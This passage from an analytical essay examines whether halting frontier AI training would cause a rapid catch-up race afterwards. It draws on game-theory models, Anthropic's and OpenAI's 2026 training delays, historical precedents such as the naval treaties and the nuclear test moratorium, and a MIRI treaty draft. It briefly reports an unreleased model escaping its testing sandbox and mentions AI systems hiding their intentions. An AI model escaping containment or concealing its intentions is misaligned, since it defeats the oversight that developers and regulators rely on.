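The second term represents methods spreading from the leader. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and closes 10.6% of the gap each month by learning from the leader. This learning accounts for 81% of its progress at the start. If the leader stops completely, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

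Most of the gap closes early, however. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*

where *u* is the amount it gains by copying, divided by the amount it gains from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. A six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up imply that *u* is about 3.9. On those figures the follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. A leader that stops alone for half a year would still be ahead, but with less than a third of its former advantage. Gan took the six and twelve months from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much of a follower's progress comes from copying.

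The leader keeps some advantages through a halt because it can prepare too, usually with more money and chips. According to Plan A's figures, American developers would still have ten times as much compute as Chinese developers if a halt closed the gap between their models, so they might quickly pull ahead again. A halt would matter more among companies in one country, where several may be able to afford a similar data centre.

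### Why close races are less careful

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can finish sooner by skimping on safety precautions. In the model's equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choices. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the risk of disaster, especially if winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

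A version with two teams that know each other's skill shows why it matters how close they are in skill. Each team takes a level of care *s* between 0 and 1. Disaster is certain if the winning team's *s* is 0 and is prevented if it is 1. The team with the higher skill minus care wins, and the more skilled team is ahead in skill by *Δ*. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

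If the leader takes care *s*, the follower can overtake it by taking slightly less care than *s* − *Δ*. Its chance of a safe win is then also about *s* − *Δ*. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

The right-hand side is the most care the leader can take without giving up the race. If each team thinks the other's victory is as bad as a disaster, *e* is 1. A lead of 0.5 then gives a 50% chance of disaster, and a halt that cuts the lead to 0.25 raises the chance to 75%. When *e* is 0.5, the same cut raises it from zero to 50%.

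New entrants have a similar effect, because they make a close second place more likely. If teams' skills fall at random between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second best by an average of 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams. Going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from a third to a sixth and, at full enmity, raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. These figures illustrate the mechanism but are little guide to its size, since nobody knows how to measure a real company's lead in units of care.

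After a long halt, risk-taking may well matter more than skill. If every serious competitor has plenty of chips and knows the same published methods, the months a company could save by skipping safety tests may exceed any lead it still has.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises as teams know more about each other. This is a problem for supporters of halts. Few governments would trust a halt without inspections, but inspectors who count chips to check compliance may also reveal how close the rivals are. The inequality also assumes that each team sets its own level of care. A law requiring every developer to complete the same tests after a halt would, if enforced, stop the follower from overtaking in this way.

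### A fixed date and a random date

How much the end date matters depends on the cost of staying ready. In an example with invented numbers, keeping a company ready to start a large training run immediately costs 2 a month, and being first after the halt is worth 100.

Suppose a company must spend 2 a month to stay ready to race, and wins 100 if it is ready when the halt ends. If the halt has a 1 in 60 chance of ending in any month, without warning, a month of readiness returns 100/60, or 1.67, on average, which is less than the 2 it costs. If everyone knows the end date, the company can wait until the last month, spend 2 and win 100.

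The random date discourages readiness only because of the numbers chosen. Readiness breaks even at a monthly chance of 1 in 50, so the random date would not deter anyone if people expected a somewhat shorter halt. If being first were worth 1,000, a month of readiness would return 16.7 on average. Those who fear a restart race usually think the prize is enormous, and the larger it is, the less effective hiding the date becomes. Readiness may also cost less than it seems. If a company's chips earn enough from customers during the halt to cover a quarter of the monthly cost, the cost falls to 1.5, and standing ready is profitable even at a chance of 1 in 60.

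Rivals can make the same calculation. With a known date and one month of preparation, 49 equally matched companies could each pay 2 for an expected prize of slightly more than 2. If the best-prepared company tends to win, they will also start earlier. Two equal rivals expect 50 each, so each could prepare for almost 25 months and still expect a profit. A random date deters more companies. If the halt has a 1 in 30 chance of ending each month, one company standing ready can expect 3.33 a month, but two can expect only 1.67 each, which is less than the monthly cost of 2, so the second would do better to drop out.

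Preparation can take years, as it does for the largest data centres. If a company has to pay 2 a month for 24 months before it can compete, it spends 48 in total. A company alone in the race then gains 52, two companies gain 2 each, and three lose about 15 each. Slow preparation therefore limits the number of racers even if the end date is public, as long as companies can see who else has started. If they can't, too many may enter, and each will have a lot of money at stake on the first day after the halt.

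A possible extension discourages slow preparation much more than quick preparation. Suppose that on the end date, and every 12 months after it, there is an even chance that the authorities extend the halt for another year. A company that needs only a month to get ready still pays 2 for an expected 50. But if preparation takes two years and there are two equal rivals, the possible extension turns each company's expected gain of 2 into an expected loss of 22, because the company may have to pay for readiness through repeated extensions. A company with no rivals would still expect to gain 28.

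| Situation, for a company that decides to prepare | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Random date, 1 in 60, no rivals | −0.33 a month |
| Known date, one month of preparation, no rivals | 98 |
| Known date, two years of preparation, no rivals | 52 |
| Known date, two years of preparation, one equal rival | 2 |
| The same, with an even chance of extension each year | −22 |

Governments would find it hard to arrange a random date. A legislature debates a repeal before voting on it, and developers would probably know in advance whether a safety test was going well. If the warning is longer than the time a company needs to prepare, the company can prepare as well as if the date had been public. A month's warning would be enough to finish plans and move staff, but not to build a power station. Raising a ceiling in steps would instead make it less valuable to be ready on any one day.

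### Anthropic's delay until January

Anthropic's delay in November 2026 is a small halt with an approximate end date. Amodei's essay confirms this in the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, as do ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). The delay applies only to the start of pretraining for the next model. It did not stop AI research or sales of the company's current models. Amodei said no security incident prompted the decision.

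*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, besides delaying pretraining, the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams responsible for pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage in which a model learns from rewards) and running models to work such as alignment. Anthropic may extend the delay, so rivals know the earliest likely date when pretraining will start but can't be sure of it.

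Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had been three months ahead and had stopped all its work, it could have lost up to half its lead. The real loss is probably much smaller, since the research continues and Lifland estimated the effect on dangerous capabilities at two or three days. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose that deception.

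OpenAI responded within hours. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quoted Altman as explaining that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, OpenAI's proposal was less detailed than Anthropic's and did not mention a role for government.

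OpenAI pointed to a delay it had already made rather than offering a new one to match Anthropic's. It disclosed that in September it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, had already reported in August that the company was pausing frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test models. Altman and Brockman wanted shared safety standards partly so that more cautious companies would not fall behind.

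Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asked whether anyone else would slow down. None of these reports describes a rival that postponed a training run in response. The episode is a poor test of whether rivals prepare for an end date, because six weeks is too short to build a data centre or enter the field. It shows that two leading developers believe even a short halt sets them back against competitors and would prefer rules that bind everyone.

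### How an agreement can fail before its end date

An agreement between countries could last long enough for preparation to matter a great deal. Gan's companion paper considers a leading country and a follower that agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The gap between their models stays the same, but compute keeps doubling every six months, and either country could use it in a secret project.

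If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen model. If it cheats after a year, it has more compute and needs only 8.61 months, and after two years it needs 5.74. Gan treats this catch-up time, less any time the leader needs to restart, as the leader's window to discover the follower's project and resume its own development. The compute that each side legally accumulates therefore shortens the other's time to react.

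Gan then asks when both countries would still choose to comply. Each outcome's value combines the chance of survival, a share of control over the future and the cost of development. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond, and a country that keeps waiting while the other advances gets 0.6. These values are illustrative, and Gan has no data to estimate them.

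A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts. If *p* is the chance of discovery in time, compliance is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*)

which requires *p* to be at least 32%. Inspectors can reach that figure in a 12-month window even if they would take an average of 31 months to discover a secret project. In a shorter window they have to work faster. If *m* is the rate of discovery per month and *w* the window in months, *p* is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), so *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*.

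Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Restraint yields only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At that rate, inspectors need a window of at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9, a little over halfway through the agreement.

| Month of the agreement | Follower's catch-up time | Rate of discovery needed | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring | Would both countries still comply? |
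|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 a month | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 a month | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 a month | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 a month | 0.70 | No |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but paying them would leave each country worse off than an open race. The agreement can therefore collapse even if nobody has cheated and neither side has gained on the other. A government that foresees this has a reason to prepare for month 18.9 instead of month 36. The official end date may then matter less than when each side expects the other to lose interest in the agreement.

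Gan finds several ways to postpone the failure. If the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verify it, restraint becomes safer and more valuable, and cooperation holds until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. From that point on, the agreement has less time left than the follower would need to catch up, so Gan's game no longer applies.

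Other changes make cooperation fail sooner. If a country needs two months to restart its own development after discovering a secret project, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. The same happens if compute doubles every three months instead of six. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither country would agree to a pause.

The agreement would collapse just as it was becoming more valuable. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if they first pause together for 12 months, and 7% if they pause for 24. These figures assume that the first country to complete takeoff removes the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%, so even an agreement that lasted its full term might achieve little.

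The exact dates depend on assumptions that are easy to dispute. Gan counts a secret project as successful once it passes the leader's frozen model. But in the same example, a leader that restarts only after the full 36 months still completes takeoff first, in month 39.6. Cheating is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or a military threat.

The illustrative values also assume a milder race than the main scenario does. If the governments believed that a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would at first prefer tolerating a secret project to restarting in response, and the follower would know this. The leader's threat to restart would become believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and rising monitoring costs would end cooperation in month 10.4. If the governments thought the risk was 28%, restraint would be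 worth so little that cooperation would fail almost immediately. The figure of 18.9 is therefore not a forecast. The shrinking window is a more robust result because it follows whenever compute keeps growing while the models do not improve.

Countries that are more alike have even less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader, and relies only on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months from the start. At the ordinary cost of monitoring, cooperation never begins. This makes it harder to satisfy a weaker country. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argued that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Gan's model partly supports this argument. If the leader is expected to win 60% of control in a race, instead of half, an agreement lasts only until month 2.9, because the follower gains less from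 restraint and more from cheating. Letting the follower catch up might make the agreement fairer, but would also leave both countries less time to respond.

Gan suggests an earlier end date as one remedy. In the main example, an agreement that lasted just under 26 months would have less than 6.89 months left when cooperation was no longer worthwhile. A follower that started cheating then could not overtake the leader before the scheduled restart. It could still secretly narrow the gap in those months and begin the open race closer behind, an advantage that Gan's game does not include.

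## What happened when other restrictions ended

Nobody has halted AI development for long enough to test the models in the previous sections, whose results depend heavily on guessed numbers. But governments have restricted other technologies and later lifted the restrictions, and wars have interrupted progress in a few others. If stored-up inputs generally cause a jump in progress, some of these cases should show one.

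### A search through several hundred curves

In a 2023 essay for AI Impacts, Heninger searched systematically for such cases. He used two collections of data. One has 135 entries, most of which record a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. The other has 21 case studies of how good a technology was, mostly measured by record performances. Together they gave him several hundred graphs.

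He first looked for the pattern the overhang argument predicts: steady growth, a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. When he found it, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the war moved industry to more urgent work, and apart from a new record in 1947 little happened until 1963. That year a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. The crucial input had therefore kept improving during the years when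 the cars did not. The records soon stalled again, without quite returning to the trend of the 1920s and 1930s.

Heninger notes that few people invested much in record-breaking cars. He suggests that if the field had mattered more, somebody would have fitted a jet engine earlier and progress would have been smoother. That is plausible for a pause that nobody enforces. Under a binding halt on AI, developers could not use their better chips early, and the importance of the technology would only make them hurry more once the halt ended.

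The graph for optical cables looked most like the prediction, but no outside event had caused the pause. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts, because each design reached its limits before physicists found a better one.

Heninger's example of a ban that ended completely was Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved greatly in those years and producers abroad kept operating, so American producers might have restarted with much lower costs. He could not find comparable cost figures from before and after the ban. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which he takes as a sign that alcohol did not suddenly become much cheaper. This is weak evidence, since the ban ended during the Great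 Depression, when people had less to spend.

He also uses nuclear power to argue that people do not expect overhangs in other fields. American reactors were becoming cheaper in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of looser rules hope construction costs will fall tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. If they believed in full catch-up, they would extend the old trend to the present and expect costs to fall a millionfold. One reader replied that the trend could not have continued anyway, because no reactor can cost less than its steel and concrete. The reader still expected some catch-up, after a slow start while the industry trained new workers, because engineers have developed reactor designs that hardly anyone has built.

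Heninger concluded that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if governments lifted the ban at all, though he still thinks an overhang is plausible enough to consider. His search suggests that automatic catch-up is unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about how often catch-up follows when the conditions for it exist, because he does not report how many of the several hundred technologies had a pause imposed from outside. If only three did, and the true rate of catch-up were 63%, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that none of them caught up.

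### Whether compute is a special input

The main objection to Heninger's conclusion, from a reader on the AI Impacts site, is that AI progress might be limited mainly by compute, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not developers pause. The reader expected many other technologies to develop no overhang because their main constraint is research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause.

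Heninger's own best example, the land speed record, supports this. Makers of record-breaking cars bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so a pause in their work could not slow jet engine development. AI is a much larger part of the market for its chips, as Heninger argues, but on the estimates given earlier, the leading developers' research and training used only about a fifth of those chips. So a halt that leaves commercial use alone would resemble the land speed case more than his argument suggests, at least until customers lost interest in models that had stopped improving.

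Another reader thought the history of AI was the best evidence, because new hardware has often let researchers quickly beat existing records with methods that older machines could not run. That history shows that AI can make fast use of better hardware, but not what happens after several years without large training runs, when some of the people who know how to do them may have left.

### Why a temporary halt might not end

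Heninger argues that examples are lacking mainly because governments seldom lift a ban all at once, so the first premise usually fails. When a ban is due to expire, the coalition that won it still exists and now has the advantage of defending existing law, while the industry that opposed it probably has less money and influence than before. Congress, for instance, set the Bush-era tax cuts to expire after ten years and then made them permanent for most people. A ban that does end often leaves stricter rules behind, as the moratorium on recombinant DNA research did in the 1970s. By then investors and skilled workers may also have lost their enthusiasm and moved elsewhere.

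Heninger cites a study of closely decided state referendums in which about 40% of the winning policies were still in force a century later. That supports his view that policies last, but about 60% did not, and most of those disappeared within a few decades, soon enough to matter for a halt on AI.

A critic in the 2023 debate drew a different lesson from the same tendency. This critic saw a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, and thought such a long pause would probably do more harm than good. This could happen if a government extended a pause it had meant to be short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its older nuclear plants, and the moratorium became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. A pause on AI might be especially hard to end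 if developers first had to prove their systems safe, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is not hiding its intentions.

The critic also expected the overhang itself to prolong a pause. Governments would see that lifting the pause might make capabilities jump almost overnight, and that the jump would be larger the longer they waited, so they might keep extending the pause or lift it very slowly. If so, fear of an overhang makes an abrupt end less likely, at least while governments control the decision.

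Governments might not stay in control of a halt. The critic calculated that even if an international ban raised the cost of producing chips by 1,000%, about a decade of the usual fall in the price of computation would cancel the increase. Enforcing a permanent halt would become steadily harder, and the critic thought it might eventually take something close to a global police state. Without one, a halt could end through evasion even if nobody repealed it. The build-up would then be very large, and no government would have planned for the restart.

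One of the critic's precedents for a temporary ban that became permanent is the nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958. It led to a treaty in 1963, but the moratorium itself collapsed in 1961. It belongs with the cases below, in which the people under a restriction could prepare for its end.

| Restriction | What it limited | What could still improve | Was the end date known? |
|---|---|---|---|
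| Naval treaties, 1922 to 1936 | The number and size of battleships, and the size of their guns | Ship designs, engines and aircraft | Yes, for new battleships from 1930 and for the limits on size from the end of 1934 |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961 | Nuclear explosions | Bomb designs, computers and missiles | No |
| Drug patents | Sales by anyone without the patent holder's permission | Rivals' ability to make the drug | Usually, though a court can bring it forward |
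| Iran nuclear deal, from 2015 | Centrifuges and enriched uranium | Better centrifuges, within limits | Yes, with different dates for different limits |

### Battleships after 1936

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed in 1922 to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) also limited later ships to 35,000 tons each and their guns to 16 inches, and capped each country's total tonnage. It included a schedule for resuming construction, under which Britain and the United States could each begin two battleships in 1931, two more in 1932 and so on, up to a total of 15 by 1939.

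The countries extended the ban before it ran out, much as Heninger would expect. In 1930 they agreed not to begin any of the replacement ships due from 1931 to 1936, and NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the article. Britain and the United States each gave up ten replacements. The countries did not extend the ban a second time.

Britain prepared before the treaties lapsed. Its designers had started work in 1928 on ships they hoped to start building in 1931, and they resumed that work in 1935. Because heavy guns take a long time to make, the navy chose their size in October 1935, more than a year before it could legally start on the ships. It ordered one of the ships, *Prince of Wales*, in July 1936. On 1 January 1937, the day after the treaties lapsed, British builders laid the keels of *King George V* and *Prince of Wales*. By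 the end of July, they had begun three more ships of the same class.

This was a restart race in the sense of the fifth premise, but it did not cause a jump in British naval power. *King George V* entered service in October 1940, 45 months after construction began. Five battleships in a year was about Britain's normal rate just before the First World War, so Britain was not building faster than before the halt. One reason is that British companies had lost much of their capacity to make armour and heavy gun mountings, which hardly anyone but the navy bought. Aircraft and engines had other buyers and kept improving.

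Preparing early also left Britain with smaller guns than the United States. Britain chose 14-inch guns because it hoped all the naval powers would accept that limit in a new treaty. The United States and France did, in March 1936, but Japan refused, and the limit for the others then went back up to 16 inches. The Americans had not yet begun their new battleships and could still switch to the larger guns. Britain kept its 14-inch guns because changing them would have delayed the ships.

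Japan both prepared for the end of the limits on size and caused it. Under the 1922 treaty, the limits would have continued after 1936 unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Time reported that all the world had long expected this. The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), noted in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that the treaty would stay in force for two more years, which gave governments time to consider what should follow.

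Japan appears to have begun designing the *Yamato* class, the largest battleships ever built, before it renounced the naval treaties. General histories usually say the studies began afterward, but Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018), an article on a specialist hobby site that draws on the papers of the designer Yuzuru Hiraga, gives earlier dates. Hiraga sketched a 62,000-ton battleship in September 1929. Work on 46-centimetre (about 18-inch) guns began in April 1934, designers drew two complete ships that July, and the naval staff ordered an official design in October. If these dates are right, serious work began at least eight months before Japan gave notice. The work was legal because the treaty limited only what countries built.

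The fifth premise is that a known end date makes people prepare. In Japan, the desire to build probably also helped bring about the end date, since a navy that wanted forbidden ships had a reason to end the treaty. According to Warship Projects, the head of the design department, Kikuo Fujimoto, had planned construction as far ahead as 1950. He expected the Americans to match Japan's guns by 1941, and wanted the new ships to have room for even larger ones by then.

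The Japanese navy tested parts of the new design on ships it was allowed to have. It tried out gun turret arrangements on cruisers and put the diesel engines it hoped to use into a submarine tender. The engines produced about 14,000 horsepower instead of the 30,000 the designers wanted, and the navy eventually returned to steam. AI developers under a ceiling could likewise use small training runs to discard methods that don't work before trying them in a large one.

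Other countries had some warning but few details. United Press Association's *Secret Building*, a dispatch from London in February 1936, described a report that Japan was planning surprise construction for the day the treaty ended. Many people believed that Japan could not afford it. An American drawing of the ships made in the summer of 1944 was still crude and inaccurate, according to NavWeaps, and the US Navy did not confirm the size of their guns until 1946. A large training run might be easier to hide than a battleship, but the data centre it runs in would be no easier to hide.

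Japan laid down the battleship *Yamato* in November 1937 and put it into service on 16 December 1941, six days after Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship *Prince of Wales*. The treaties had limited aircraft carriers but not aircraft, which improved enough in those years to make battleships far less useful. Developers who spend a halt preparing for one very large training run could make a similar mistake if a different method turns out to matter more.

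Several readers of Heninger's essay proposed the naval treaties as the missing example of an overhang, noting that the American navy's tonnage grew almost sixfold from 1940 to 1945. Heninger concluded that the available figures were unreliable, with some off by a factor of ten. The growth also began years after the treaties had lapsed, and the Second World War is a much simpler explanation for it.

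### Nuclear tests after 1961

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. They did not agree on how long the pause would last. The United States offered one year, then extended it. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower said the country was free to test again but promised to announce any test in advance. After that, the pause continued although none of the three was bound to observe it.

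The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that they would resume testing in the autumn. The Soviet Union announced the decision publicly on 30 August and carried out the first test on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest in history. Preparations for tests on this scale must have been well advanced before the announcement.

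The United States was only partly ready to resume nuclear testing. It tested underground on 15 September 1961 but did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, a delay of only two months in restarting made cooperation fail much sooner. The American delay was not decisive, because the country still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. A rival in AI might gain more from an eight-month lead, since better models can speed up work on the next ones.

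In a speech in March 1962, President Kennedy argued that the United States could not have stayed ready to test nuclear weapons. In a free society, he said, the best scientists will not keep preparing for an experiment that may never take place, and large laboratories cannot remain on alert while they wait for another country to break an agreement. The random end date described in the previous section creates the same problem, since staying ready is expensive and it is hard to keep people working on the preparations. The uncertainty discouraged the United States from preparing but not the Soviet Union, which chose the date itself. Hiding the end date of an AI halt would likewise not discourage a party that could end the halt itself.

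This case comes closer to catch-up than any in Heninger's collection. The world's nuclear powers carried out 55 tests in 1957 and 116 in 1958, when they hurried to finish before the pause began. They carried out none in 1959, three in 1960 (all by France, which had not joined the moratorium), 71 in 1961 and a record 178 in 1962. From 1959 to 1962 they averaged 63 a year, slightly more than in 1957. The countries therefore made up for all the tests they had missed if the baseline is 1957, but for very few if it is the 1958 rush.

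The burst was possible because work on weapons had continued during the pause. Laboratories had designed new bombs with the help of better computers, and the Los Alamos laboratory had carried out dozens of experiments with tiny nuclear yields. A cap on AI training runs that still allowed small experiments would be similar. But the number of tests does not measure the quality of the weapons, and it is hard to say how much better the bombs of 1962 were than they would have been without the pause.

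In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. To win support for it, the American government promised to keep its laboratories well staffed, continue underground tests, improve its ability to detect foreign tests and stay ready to resume atmospheric testing at short notice. For years it kept a base on Johnston Island in the Pacific ready for atmospheric tests. This policy addressed Kennedy's complaint, because underground tests gave scientists real work to do. A halt on AI that let developers keep training smaller models would similarly make it easier to stay ready to train larger ones, both for developers who comply and for those planning to cheat.

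### Drug patents

Companies that make generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines, routinely prepare for the end of a restriction. A patent keeps them off the market until a publicly known date. In 1984 an American court ruled that a company infringed a patent if it tested its copy before that date. Because regulators take a long time to approve a drug, the ruling would have given patent holders extra years without competition after their patents expired. Congress reversed it within months. Generic companies may now make and test a patented drug to seek approval, and several are often ready to sell as soon as the patent expires. Prices then fall quickly, as Congress intended.

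Some legal systems treat testing and stockpiling differently. In 2000, a World Trade Organization panel accepted a Canadian rule that let companies test patented drugs but rejected another that let them stockpile the drugs during a patent's last six months. The European Union, by contrast, passed a law in 2019 that allowed stockpiling in the last six months of some extended patents. A halt on AI could similarly distinguish between planning a large training run and accumulating the chips for it.

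American law also created a race to be first. The first generic company to challenge a patent can earn 180 days in which later applicants may not compete with it. For some drugs, companies knew the earliest date the regulator would accept an application, and they paid people to camp outside its office to apply first. In 2003 the rules changed so that all companies that apply on the first day share the 180 days. They still have to be ready that day, but they gain nothing by arriving a few hours earlier.

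A generic company copies a drug that already exists, so the end of a patent is more like followers catching up with a stalled leader than a leader jumping ahead. The race is also fairly safe, because even after the patent expires, every company has to show the regulator that its copy works like the original. An AI halt would end similarly if developers still had to pass the same safety tests afterwards, though regulators know far better how to test a copied drug than a new model.

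### The dated limits on Iran's nuclear programme

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. The restrictions had different end dates. An embargo on arms sales was due to end in 2020. The main limits on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, were due to end in about 2026, and the limits on the purity and quantity of enriched uranium in about 2031. Meanwhile, Iran was allowed to do some research on better centrifuges.

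Opponents, including Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, argued that the dates gave Iran a timetable for approaching a bomb legally. President Obama, whose government had negotiated the deal, accepted part of this argument. The deal was meant to ensure that, for at least ten years, Iran would need about a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Obama acknowledged that once Iran had advanced centrifuges, in about years 13 to 15, that time could shrink almost to zero, which would have left governments with almost no response window. Supporters thought that the years gained were worth having and that later governments could negotiate again or use force if necessary.

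The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, before the main limits expired, so nobody found out what Iran would have done when they did. President Trump gave the end dates as one of his reasons for leaving, and the dates affected the outcome mainly by giving the deal's opponents a reason to abandon it early. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, compared with the 3.67% that the deal allowed. By 2023, American officials estimated that it could produce enough material for a bomb in about two weeks.

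An international halt on AI could lose support in the same way if one side came to believe the other was only waiting for it to end. Iran recovered quickly partly because the deal had left much of its capacity intact. Iran had put most of the centrifuges it removed into monitored storage instead of destroying them, and its engineers had kept working on better ones.

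## Limiting what builds up during the halt

An agreement on AI could try to prevent a recovery as quick as Iran's by limiting chips and research as well as large training runs. If the limits worked, developers would have little stored up when the halt ended, and the second premise of the overhang argument would no longer hold.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a detailed treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has fifteen articles and is meant for a coalition led by the United States and China. The AI Futures Project calls this general kind of shutdown "Plan S" and treats it as one of the alternatives to its own Plan A.

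### What the MIRI draft restricts

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers may also spend up to 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall those models, but they can limit how much people improve them.

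Grok 4's training run was 500 times larger than the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to allow for improvements in training methods. Companies could keep running their existing models, but to train a new model as good as Grok 4 within the limit, they would need methods 500 times as efficient. That would take between five and six years if efficiency triples each year. It would take about a year and a half at MIRI's estimated rate for matching existing models, which is 60-fold a year.

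Owners of more than 16 connected H100s, or chips of equal power, would have to move them into a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week on them and one of 10²⁴ would take about two years, so a small unmonitored cluster could break the ban only slowly. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

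Under the draft, factories could keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked every one. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, could cap yearly production to allow only the replacement of old chips and modest expansion. The cap would be optional, but much of the draft's effect on an overhang depends on it. In the earlier three-year example, the world's stock of chips almost tripled with factories making the same chips at a constant rate.

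AI chips would improve more slowly because the draft restricts research into better chips and ways of making them. It also restricts work on better general training methods and on training a model across many small sites. Officials would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

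### Why a fixed limit loosens by itself

As methods improve, a fixed limit in FLOP permits more capable models, so the authorities would have to keep lowering it. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink at the same rate, or its owners could train forbidden models faster each year. The table assumes methods improve threefold a year.

| Years since the start | Original run that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP now matches | Limit that holds capability steady | Largest unmonitored cluster |
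|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 H100s |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 0.6 of an H100 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 0.07 of an H100 |

By the fifth year, inspectors would have to monitor good gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try, which is one of their main reasons for restricting research. They also worry about sudden discoveries, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would reduce the safe cluster from 16 chips to about two with little or no warning.

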